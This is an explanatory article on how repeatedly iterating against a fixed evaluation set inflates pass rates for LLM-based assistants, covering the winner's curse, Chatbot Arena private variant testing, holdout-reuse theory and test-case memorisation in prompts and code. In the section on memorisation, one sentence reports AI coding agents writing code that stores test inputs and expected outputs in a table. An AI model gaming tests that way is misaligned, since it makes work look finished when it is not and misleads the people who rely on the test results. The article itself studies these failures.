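# Overfitting an Evaluation Set Through Repeated Iteration

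## Evaluation sets and the practice of developing against them

Overfitting means fitting a system so closely to particular examples that its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The standard case involves training data, the examples from which a machine learning model learns. A team can also overfit a system to its test examples if it runs the same tests many times and uses each result to decide the next change. Teams that build products on large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) work this way because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its instructions. The quickest way to learn whether a change helped is to try it on some examples and count the successes.

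### Cases, graders and the pass rate

Suppose an online shop has an AI support assistant that answers questions about orders, returns and refunds. The assistant consists of a language model from an outside supplier, a prompt (the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation) and a few tools, such as one that looks up an order. To test the assistant, the shop's developers write cases, each of which pairs a customer's message with the criteria that a good response must meet. A fixed collection of cases is an evaluation set, which practitioners also call an "eval" or "suite".

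A grader decides whether the assistant's output passes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, language models and people. In one of its examples, a frustrated customer asks for a refund. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that the ticket is marked resolved. A language model reads the conversation and judges whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Code is cheap and consistent, but it rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. A language model can grade free text, but somebody has to check its verdicts against human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

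The pass rate is the share of cases that the system passes. When a case has several checks, one option is to count it as a pass only if it meets all of them. *AI Evals*, an FAQ by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends this "pass-all" rate to teams that want a single number. If 80 of 100 examples pass every check, the rate is 80%.

The score depends on the grader as well as the system. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The score also varies between runs because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Anthropic calculates that an assistant with a 75% chance of passing a case on any one attempt has about a 42% chance of passing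 it three times in a row.

### The development loop

Once developers have an evaluation set, they work in a loop. They run all the cases, read the conversations that failed and form a view of what went wrong. They then change something, such as a sentence of the prompt, a piece of code or the model itself, and run all the cases again. They keep the change if the pass rate rises and usually undo it if it falls. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, calls the phases Define, Test, Diagnose and Fix, and suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change.

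A sentence added to a prompt to fix one behaviour can break another, and developers will not notice unless they run all the tests. In Commey's experiment, adding a block of generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, cut its passes on a set of document-based questions from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Other additions, which spelled out the required output format more firmly, improved the same model's results at extracting data.

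The bank Nubank uses the loop to develop assistants that serve real customers. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. When an evaluator flags a failure, such as the assistant skipping address verification, the team traces it to one component of the prompt, fixes that component and evaluates again. Only versions whose scores improve or stay stable go on to an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares their outcomes.

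Developing against an evaluation set seems to have worked for Nubank's card-delivery assistant. The two variants that improved most on the evaluation set, where the failure rate fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, also gained most with customers, rising 37 points on a satisfaction score that the bank collects straight after a support conversation. A variant that barely improved on the evaluation set gained almost nothing in satisfaction. But many of the changes were substantial. Over successive versions, the team gave the assistant new tools, a structured procedure and the power to reissue a card without a human. Nubank's correlation is therefore weaker evidence about repeatedly rewording a prompt.

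Developers routinely rerun evaluations, sometimes hundreds of times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) draws on records of 574 runs of the benchmark for one analytics assistant, though not every run necessarily followed a change chosen because of an earlier score. Developers can also automate the process with a prompt optimiser, a program, usually built on a language model, that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score. Nubank ran one for about 500 iterations to improve the instructions for its language-model graders, then measured the result on the 30% of labelled examples it had held back.

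Practitioners disagree about when to write the cases. Anthropic advises starting early, with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. It also recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes cases for a planned ability before the assistant has it and then iterates until the assistant performs well. A passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in 2024 describes the same approach for prompts, in which the developer collects messages on which the model fails and then finds a prompt that makes those tests pass.

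In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no." They argue that a language model can fail in more ways than anyone can anticipate, so a team that writes evaluators in advance will spend effort on metrics unrelated to its product's quality. They recommend that the team first read real outputs, then write evaluators for the errors it finds. They make an exception for constraints the team can state exactly from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

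The disagreement is only about whether to write a test before anyone has seen the failure. Anthropic also sends developers to the bug tracker and the support queue for their first cases, and *AI Evals* also tells them to build a repeatable set and run it whenever they change the application. When the tests are written affects how well the cases match what users need, but it has much less effect on overfitting, which depends on how the team uses the cases. On that point, Husain and Shankar warn in their FAQ that a team passing 100% of its cases is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful.

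### Adaptive overfitting and the adaptivity gap

Adaptive reuse means scoring on the same cases again after making changes based on earlier scores on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that cases used this way still measure performance but also become part of the search that determines which version the team ends up with.

Adaptive overfitting is the overfitting that adaptive reuse causes: the score rises on the reused cases more than it would on fresh ones. Fresh cases are new cases from the same source, scored by the same grader, that played no part in development. The exact definition comes from a study of machine learning competitions by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Translated into pass rates, it runs as follows. Let $f$ be one version of the assistant, $S$ the evaluation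 set of $n$ cases, and $D$ the source from which the cases came. Write $g(f,x)=1$ if version $f$ passes case $x$, and $0$ if it fails. Then

$$p_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S} g(f,x), \qquad p_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[g(f,x)],$$

and the adaptivity gap is $p_S(f)-p_D(f)$, the pass rate on the reused cases minus the expected pass rate on fresh ones. Roelofs and colleagues write the gap the other way round, as $L_D(f)-L_S(f)$, because they work with a loss $L$, which counts errors. If the loss is simply the failure rate, then $L=1-p$ and the two expressions are equal.

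If the developers had chosen $f$ without looking at $S$, the gap would be zero on average. It would seldom be exactly zero, since any particular hundred cases may happen to be a little easy or a little hard for that version. Adaptive reuse makes $f$ depend on $S$, which violates an assumption behind the usual statistical guarantee that the score on a sample lies close to the true rate.

The gap is a property of one finished version. Zhang and colleagues estimate a slightly different quantity, the performance you would expect on fresh cases if you reran the whole tuning procedure on a new sample and deployed the result. That quantity is more useful for comparing two tuning methods, whereas a team with one assistant to release mostly wants to know about the version it has.

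The definition is narrow because it requires fresh cases to share the source and the grader. If customers start asking about a product that did not exist when the developers collected the cases, the assistant may do badly on those questions, but this is distribution shift, a change in the inputs, which Roelofs and colleagues expressly treat separately. If the grader scores long apologies too highly, an assistant that learns to apologise at length will score well on old and new cases alike, and the adaptivity gap will be zero. *TextReg* (2026) uses a different definition. Its term *prompt distributional overfitting* covers prompts that still do well on held-out samples from the original source but deteriorate on harder variants or related tasks, so a prompt can have this fault without an adaptivity gap.

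Ordinary overfitting is more direct, because the training algorithm sees the examples and adjusts the model's internal parameters to fit them. Researchers expect this, so they don't report the score on training data as an estimate of quality. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the rule as "Anything goes on the training set", with models ranked on a separate test set. Adaptive overfitting can still occur despite that separation, because people see the test scores and respond to them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that contestants in a machine learning competition have full access to the training set, but for a fixed holdout set they see only the score of each model they submit. They can submit repeatedly, however, and each score reveals a little about the holdout examples.

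The developers of a support assistant see the score and also read the failed conversations in full, then write new instructions with those conversations in mind. Often they change only the prompt, not the model's parameters, and have no examples to fit it to except those in the evaluation set, which therefore serves as both training data and test data.

In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimiser reached 95.3% accuracy on the test examples when it received them as feedback, and 73.4% when the experimenters withheld them. The difference of about 22 points compares two optimisation runs on the same examples, so it is not strictly an adaptivity gap, which would compare one prompt on old and new cases. Giving an optimiser the test examples is also an extreme case; in ordinary work, overfitting is slower and can happen without anyone intending it. *Prompt Fiddling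 Considered Harmful*, a researcher's blog post, describes small tweaks and rephrasings over a long project that leave prompts fitted to the test set. It objects only to prompt engineering against examples that are supposed to be held out. This overfitting can happen even if the developer never copies a case into the prompt, because each time they use a result to decide which change to keep, some information about the examples enters the system. *AI Evals* makes this point about tuning a language-model grader, and the same reasoning applies to the assistant.

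### Regression suites and contaminated models

Some evaluation sets are meant for the team to fit. Anthropic separates capability suites, which should start at a low pass rate and show what the assistant cannot yet do, from regression suites. Regression suites should stay at nearly 100% and show whether the assistant can still do what it used to. Once a team has reached a high pass rate on a capability suite, the suite can "graduate" to a regression suite.

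A regression suite may well have a large adaptivity gap. The team fixed each failure and kept the case to catch any recurrence, so the assistant passes nearly everything in the suite but might pass far fewer fresh cases from the same source. This does no harm while the team uses the score only to check for regressions. A score of 100% means that the known failures have not come back in the form the team recorded, and a drop to 96% means that somebody should look at the 4% of cases that failed. The gap matters when a manager reports the 100% as the quality of the assistant, because the manager is then using the score as an estimate of $p_D$, and it is too high. Graduation makes this mistake easy, since the same cases under the same name once measured how much the assistant could do.

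In the other awkward example, there is a gap but no iteration. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories, which are also a common source of training data for language models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of three models from different companies. For certain problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the set.

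Suppose a team runs such a model on these problems once, before changing anything. The score is too high, and the model would score lower on fresh problems. This is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting, because the team hasn't reused the problems. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) draws the same distinction between test material that leaks into training data beforehand and a holdout set that loses its guarantees because somebody optimises against it.

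Subtracting the score on fresh cases from the score on old ones cannot by itself distinguish contamination from adaptive overfitting, since both make the old score higher. If the model stays the same, contamination inflates the score from the first run, while adaptive overfitting starts at zero and grows as revisions accumulate. A team could therefore score its first and latest versions on the same fresh cases and compare the two gaps. The comparison is harder to interpret if the team switched models along the way, and harder still if it picked the new model because it scored best on the evaluation set, since reusing the set to choose a model also selects for contamination. Private support conversations that have never appeared on the web carry much less risk of contamination than public benchmark problems do.

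### Forty revisions of a support assistant

The hypothetical shop's developers draw 100 cases from past support conversations and write pass criteria for each. A language model grades the responses. The first version of the prompt passes 70 of the 100 cases.

Over the following months the developers revise the prompt 40 times, without changing the underlying model, the tools or the grader. After each revision they run the same 100 cases, read the failures, and keep the revision if the pass rate has gone up. By the end the assistant passes 92 cases, and they release that version.

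The shop also asks customers, at the end of each support conversation, whether they were satisfied. About 80% said yes before the work began, and about 80% still do with the new version in use. The pass rate counts cases that met the developers' written criteria, while the satisfaction rate counts customers who were content with the help they got, so it isn't odd that satisfaction started higher. The puzzle is that the pass rate rose by 22 points and satisfaction did not change. Nobody at the shop has yet tried either version of the prompt on fresh cases, so the size of the adaptivity gap is unknown.

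## How choosing the best score inflates it

A pass rate can be too high even if no version of the assistant contains anything specific to the test cases. This can happen when developers score several versions, release the one with the highest score and quote that score as a measure of its quality. The highest score is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates how good the version is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

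### The best of 40 equally good versions

Imagine that the shop's developers had written 40 versions of the prompt in advance, and that every one of them would pass exactly 70% of fresh cases in the long run. On a particular set of 100 cases, each version's score would miss 70 by some random amount. The standard error, which is the typical size of that miss, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}}\approx 0.046,$$

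or 4.6 points. About two-thirds of the versions would score between 65 and 75.

The highest of the 40 scores will probably be well outside that range. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of $k$ scores exceeds the true rate by about $\sigma E_k$ on average, where $E_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Since $E_{40}$ is about 2.16, the expected inflation is about 10 points. The developers would release a version that scored about 80 but would pass 70% of fresh cases, the same rate as the 39 versions they rejected.

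Adding versions increases the inflation, but slowly. The best of 10 would score about 7 points too high, and the best of 400 just under 14. Adding cases reduces the inflation, also slowly. With 400 cases instead of 100, the inflation for 40 versions falls by half, to 5 points.

Releasing the top scorer is still sensible, because if the versions really differ, it is probably one of the better ones. Suppose their true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the noise. The best of 40 scores would then be about 14 points above the average version's true rate. On average, half of that lead would be real, so the developers would overestimate their gain by about 7 points.

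The least realistic assumption here is independence. All 40 prompts steer the same model through the same 100 messages, so they will pass and fail many of the same cases. An easy sample of cases raises all 40 scores together and gives no version an advantage, which means that only the part of the error that versions don't share can affect which one wins. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation becomes

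$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E_k.$$

With $\rho=0.75$ it is about 5 points, and with $\rho=0.9$ about 3.

A correlation of 0.75 is realistic for related models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared models that the same organisation had built from the same base. The median correlation between scores was 0.71 across 12 such families and 0.75 in a wider survey of 45 families. The figure varies a lot with how the models differ and how the benchmark combines its parts. Five variants that Yang and Chen trained from one small model had a median of only 0.46. Nobody has measured the correlation for the shop's prompts. Scores for two wordings of one prompt on one model may well be more closely correlated than scores for two separately trained models, in which case 5 points is too high for versions written side by side.

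The same effect appears on public leaderboards, where the competing versions are different companies' models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the problems, ranked all 173 models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller sample, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points, so the two models tied for first place at 79.2% would really score about 78.3%. This is less than the shop's 5 or 10 points because the benchmark has five times as many cases and only 13 of the 173 models were close enough to the top to be hard to separate. But it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025.

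Xu and colleagues also tested their correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half of the problems and rescoring it on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

### Luck in the cases and luck in the run

A version can score well by luck in two ways. The developers may have drawn 100 conversations that happen to suit it, or, because the model's answers vary from run to run, it may have written better answers than usual during the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

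Running the winner again on the same 100 cases produces new answers, so on average it removes the luck in the run, but not the luck in the choice of cases. Even a model that always gave the same answers would have this data noise. If one such model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second is not reliably better, and repeating the test would give 50 and 52 again.

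How much a rerun helps therefore depends on how much of the luck comes from the run and how much from the choice of problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs of each. For the median model, about a quarter of the variance in the score came from the run and the rest from the choice of problems, so even unlimited reruns would have reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.34. The factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models.

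If the shop's luck divided in the same way, unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to about 4.0. The version that scored 80, if it was the best of 40 independent versions, would average about 77 on a rerun and 70 on fresh cases. The developers might see the small drop on the rerun and conclude that they had removed the luck, when most of it remained.

A rerun on the same cases is enough only when the versions differ only in the luck of the run. If the developers had tested 40 copies of the same prompt, for example, the best copy would score about 75 and fall back to 70 on average when rerun. The more the versions differ in which cases they can handle, the less of the inflation a rerun will reveal. Only fresh cases remove both the luck of the run and the luck of which cases were chosen.

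### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about choosing the best of many scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the variant they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

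Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. The margins do overlap, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from ordinary noise.

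Arena had a better objection to Singh and colleagues' simulation of how much a company gains by testing many variants. The researchers put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's case, objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. It adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best variant. Arena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

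The 11-point estimate is more relevant to the winner's curse because it leaves out real differences. It is much smaller than 100 points but could still change a ranking, since the identical copies scored 17 points apart, with four models between them. Correlation between variants reduces the effect further. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants raise the margin needed for a statistically convincing lead only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar the related variants are.

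Arena also has an advantage over the shop because visitors keep voting after a model's release. These new votes played no part in choosing the variant, so they gradually reduce the effect of luck on the model's score. Arena's response relies on them. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for models whose makers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena added a "preliminary" label in September for any model that visitors had tested anonymously before its release.

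Arena's April 2026 policy keeps the label but asks for "enough" fresh votes instead of a fixed number. Companies can still test several variants and see the results privately. Fresh votes correct the winner's score over time, but they don't show how many variants lost. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, and the policy does neither. Willison had made a similar complaint about Arena's first reply, arguing that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, they have a reason to game the leaderboard, and the public loses information about how the others did.

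### From a fixed list to adaptive choice

The calculations so far assume that all the versions existed before anybody saw a score. Yang and Chen's guarantee requires this too, so it excludes variants that a company creates in response to benchmark results. The shop's developers wrote each revision after seeing the previous one's score, which makes the score harder to trust.

For a fixed list, the theory is simple. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For one version $f$, chosen before anyone looks at the $n$ cases, it gives

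$$\Pr\big(|p_S(f)-p_D(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With $T$ such versions, the chance that at least one of them strays by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $T$ times as large. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the developers need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. Suppose they want to be 95% sure that all 40 scores are within 5 points of the truth, so that $T=40$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. They then need about 1,480 cases. A single version would need about 740, so testing 40 instead of one only doubles the requirement. With 100 cases, the same formula guarantees only that the 40 scores are within 19 points of the truth.

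This reasoning fails when the second version depends on the first one's score. The inequality applies to a version chosen without looking at the cases, but the first score has already given the developers some information about them. The standard fix is to count every version the developers could have written in response to any possible score.

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, do this with a tree. Suppose that the shop's developers never see the cases, and that after each round they learn only whether to keep or reject the new version. There is one possible first version. The second depends on the answer to the first, so there are two possible second versions, then four possible third versions, and so on. Over 40 rounds the tree contains $2^{40}-1$ versions, or about 1.1 trillion. The developers will write only 40 of them, but the whole tree is fixed before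 the test begins, so the formula for a fixed list applies to it. Putting $2^{40}-1$ in place of $T$ gives about 6,300 cases. (The formula in the paper also counts the versions that could follow the last answer, and gives about 6,420.)

A trillion possible versions add so few cases to the requirement because the formula contains only the logarithm of their number. Each extra round doubles the size of the tree and adds about 139 cases. Drawing a new evaluation set for every round would avoid reuse, but it would take 40 sets of about 1,480 cases, or 59,000 in all, more than nine times as many as reusing one set.

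*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule behind this count, which it calls a description-length argument. Suppose everything the developers have learned from the cases fits into $b$ bits. They could then have learned at most $2^b$ different things, each leading to some next version. If each of those versions, fixed in advance, would have a misleading score with probability at most $\beta$, the version they actually write has a misleading score with probability at most $2^b\beta$. A given set of cases can therefore support more rounds when fewer bits reach the developers.

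In practice, developers learn far more than one bit per round. If they see the pass rate to the nearest percentage point, there are 101 possible answers each time, and the requirement rises from 6,300 cases to about 37,000. If they see which cases passed, each round reveals one bit for every case. No number of cases is then large enough to satisfy the bound, because adding a case increases what developers could learn by more than it increases the precision of the score. The shop's developers also read the conversations, which contain much more information than a pass or a fail.

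So this bound gives the shop no guarantee. The shop's score could still be accurate, because the bound has to cover the worst possible use of the feedback, and the developers were trying to improve the assistant.

### Good scores from random answers

The worst case can be bad, however, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show with a method they call the boosting attack. A contestant in a machine learning competition has to predict a hidden list of yes-or-no labels, and the organiser reports the accuracy of every submission. The attack needs no knowledge of the problem:

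1. The contestant submits $k$ lists of random answers.
2. The organiser reports a score for each list.
3. The contestant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and discards the rest.
4. For each label, the contestant submits the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Every remaining list agrees with the hidden labels at least half the time, and most agree slightly more often. The advantage of one list is tiny, but a majority vote adds up the advantages of all of them. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability two-thirds, the majority vote's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels that count towards the score. Choosing the best random list gains only about $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$.

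On a quiz of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of 40 random answer sheets would score about 61% and the majority vote about 63%. With 400 sheets, the best one would score about 65% and the majority vote about 86%. The contestant would still know nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The contestant did not need to know which 4,000 these were. As the number of submissions grew, the public score became badly inflated, but the final answers were no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

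This can happen without anyone cheating. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated an ordinary data analysis on variables that had no relationship to the outcome. He selected the variables that looked significant, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and again found statistically significant relationships. Statisticians call this Freedman's paradox. The second test was misleading because the first had already selected the variables that fitted the data by chance.

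Dwork and colleagues based an experiment on Freedman's and added a holdout set, which is supposed to prevent the problem. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the records for training and the other half as the holdout set. They measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both halves, and kept the attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and both exceeded a threshold. From the remaining attributes, they chose up to 500 with the largest correlations on the training half and predicted each label by a vote among them.

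With 500 attributes, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training half and the held-back half, but only 50% on fresh records. Because the first two scores agreed, an analyst would have had good reason to believe them.

The held-back half failed because the analyst used it twice, first to check the attributes and then to score the classifier built from them. By chance alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes would pass the check. Each would predict only about 50.6% of the held-back labels, but all of their errors lean in the direction that fits those records, and the vote combines these small advantages into an inflated score.

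A developer who adds sentences to a prompt can accidentally do a milder version of this. Suppose that each of the shop's 40 revisions is worthless and only redraws the results on a random quarter of the 100 cases, giving each of those cases the usual 70% chance of passing. The scores of a version and its successor then have a correlation of 0.75. The developers keep a revision only if the score rises, so each one they keep preserves most of the earlier luck and adds a little more. Starting from 70, the score after 40 rounds would be about 85 on average, although every version would pass 70% of fresh cases. If the developers instead wrote 40 versions side by side, with the same correlation between any two, the best would score only 75.

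The figure of 85 is probably too high for a real assistant. Some cases are so easy or so hard that no revision changes the result, which limits how much luck can raise the score. Even without that limit, 40 worthless revisions would rarely raise the score to 92.

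## How test cases get memorised during development

Luck alone would rarely take the shop's assistant from 70 passes to 92, so the developers' changes probably account for much of the rise. The developers read the failed conversations before each revision, and their new instructions may have improved the assistant in general or fitted it to those particular conversations. Here, a system has memorised a case when its prompt or code contains something that makes it pass that case but does little for other requests. Anyone on the team can read the prompt and code, so memorisation is easier to detect than luck.

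### Rules written for a single case

Suppose one of the 30 failing cases concerns a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. The assistant told the customer to send back the whole kettle, but the pass criteria required it to offer a new lid. The developers could add a general instruction to check whether the shop can replace a damaged part before proposing a return. Or they could write, "If a kettle lid is cracked, offer a replacement lid." Either instruction fixes the case and raises the pass rate by one point, but only the general one also helps with fresh cases about broken lampshades or missing screws.

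If cracked kettle lids come up in one conversation in a thousand, the kettle rule raises the true pass rate by at most 0.1 points. At least 0.9 points of the apparent gain are therefore adaptivity gap. A sample of 100 conversations can contain many rare problems like this, because customers have many different unusual problems. In the extreme case, all 22 of the shop's extra passes would come from rules this narrow, each for a different problem that is equally rare. If the first version's true rate was 70%, the final version would then pass 92% of the evaluation set and about 72% of fresh cases.

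*TextReg* draws the same contrast for a task in which a model counts objects in a list. A broad rule tells the model to go through the items one by one before giving the total. A narrow rule tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. *TextReg* defines the scope of a rule as its average relevance to the inputs, from 0 to 1, and the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(p)=|p|\,\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big),$$

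where $|p|$ is the prompt's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules. A long prompt made of broad rules can still have a low value. Nobody can measure scope directly, so in practice the method asks a language model only whether an edit has made the prompt narrower or broader.

Prompts can grow quickly when an optimiser adds corrections after each round. *TextReg* tracked TextGrad, an earlier optimiser that rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism of a model's answers. Over 12 rounds of three examples each, its prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 on average. TextGrad optimised the prompts on puzzles with three objects, and *TextReg* then tested them on puzzles with seven. Accuracy on the harder puzzles was 42.0% at the start, 43.2% after nine rounds and 39.8% after 12.

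On held-out puzzles with three objects, however, TextGrad's prompts had improved scores from 91.0% to 92.2% on one task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. The longer prompts were better on fresh cases from the original source, and the damage appeared only when conditions changed. The seven-object puzzles were harder, and the researchers also ran them on different models from the one they had used for optimisation. In a smaller experiment with no change of task, TextGrad tripled the length of a prompt for writing sentences from a list of given words, and the share of acceptable sentences fell from 87% to 83%.

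Prompt length alone does not explain the harm. An optimiser called REVOLVE produced prompts of 131 tokens that reached 43.9% accuracy on the seven-object puzzles, while *TextReg*'s method produced longer prompts, at 160 tokens, that reached 47.0%. *TextReg*'s method sorts each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. When an edit has made the prompt much longer or narrower, it also asks for a more compact or more general rewrite. On the original three-object puzzles, it scored about two points lower than TextGrad.

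### Cases copied into the prompt or the code

Developers often put worked examples in a prompt because language models imitate them well, and the evaluation set is a convenient source. Suppose the shop's developers paste in the kettle conversation with an ideal reply. The kettle case then tests little more than whether the model can repeat a reply already in its prompt. The example may still help on new cases by showing the right tone or how to offer a spare part, but passing the kettle case is no longer evidence of that. If the developers pasted in ten failing cases, the pass rate could rise from 70 to 80 without any improvement in the replies other customers receive.

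Some prompt optimisers automatically choose examples to include in the prompt. *GEPA* (2025) introduces an optimiser of the same name and compares it with an older one, MIPROv2. By token count, MIPROv2's prompts were mostly examples and GEPA's were mostly instructions. Examples distort the score if they are also in the evaluation set, but not if they come from a separate training set.

Changing the names in an example copied from a test case does not prevent memorisation. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* instructs its optimiser not to reuse the scenario of any case it has received, even in paraphrase, because "the solver pattern-matches on the STORY, not the names". The instructions recommend an abstract rule with no example over a disguised copy. The researchers then checked the 19 resulting prompts for literal copying, though not paraphrase, by searching for any run of eight words that also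 occurred in the benchmark data. Sixteen had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer template.

Code can memorise a case more completely than a prompt can. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool reports the wrong status for any order split into two deliveries, and one test case involves such an order. A developer adds a line that returns "partly delivered" for that order number. The case passes, but every other customer with a split order still gets the wrong answer. The kettle rule would help the occasional customer, whereas this line has no effect on fresh cases. AI coding agents have written similar code, storing test inputs and their expected outputs in a table.

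A less blatant example comes from computer hardware. The industry consortium SPEC publishes SPEC CPU 2017, a set of 43 processor benchmarks whose results depend partly on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of one test program and its data to speed that program up. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reproduces the notice, which describes the change as having "narrow applicability", and counts over 2,500 affected results. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* counts over 2,600. Like the kettle rule, such a narrow change might occasionally help another program, but the benchmark score would greatly exaggerate how often it does.

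### An optimiser that wrote an answer key

An optimiser can copy cases without any developer deciding to do so. The GEPA procedure, as Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, describe it, has five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool of candidates, each of which does best on at least one validation task.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training tasks.
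3. A language model reads the full record of those runs, including comments on what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revision scores better on the same few tasks, the program scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

Text from the training tasks can enter the prompt at step 3. The validation tasks contribute only scores.

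In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for planning and one for research. Each report gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a wrong answer. Otherwise the score depends on whether the links work, whether the cited pages are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judge relevance and support.

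The optimiser had 24 training tasks on 12 topics and 24 validation tasks on 12 others. The held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 further topics, so no topic appeared in more than one set. In the main run, the validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. The held-out score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The improvement was real, but the validation gain overstated it by a factor of about 2.6.

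Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The held-out gain was positive every time, while the gap varied almost fivefold. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second seed | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
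| Third seed | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

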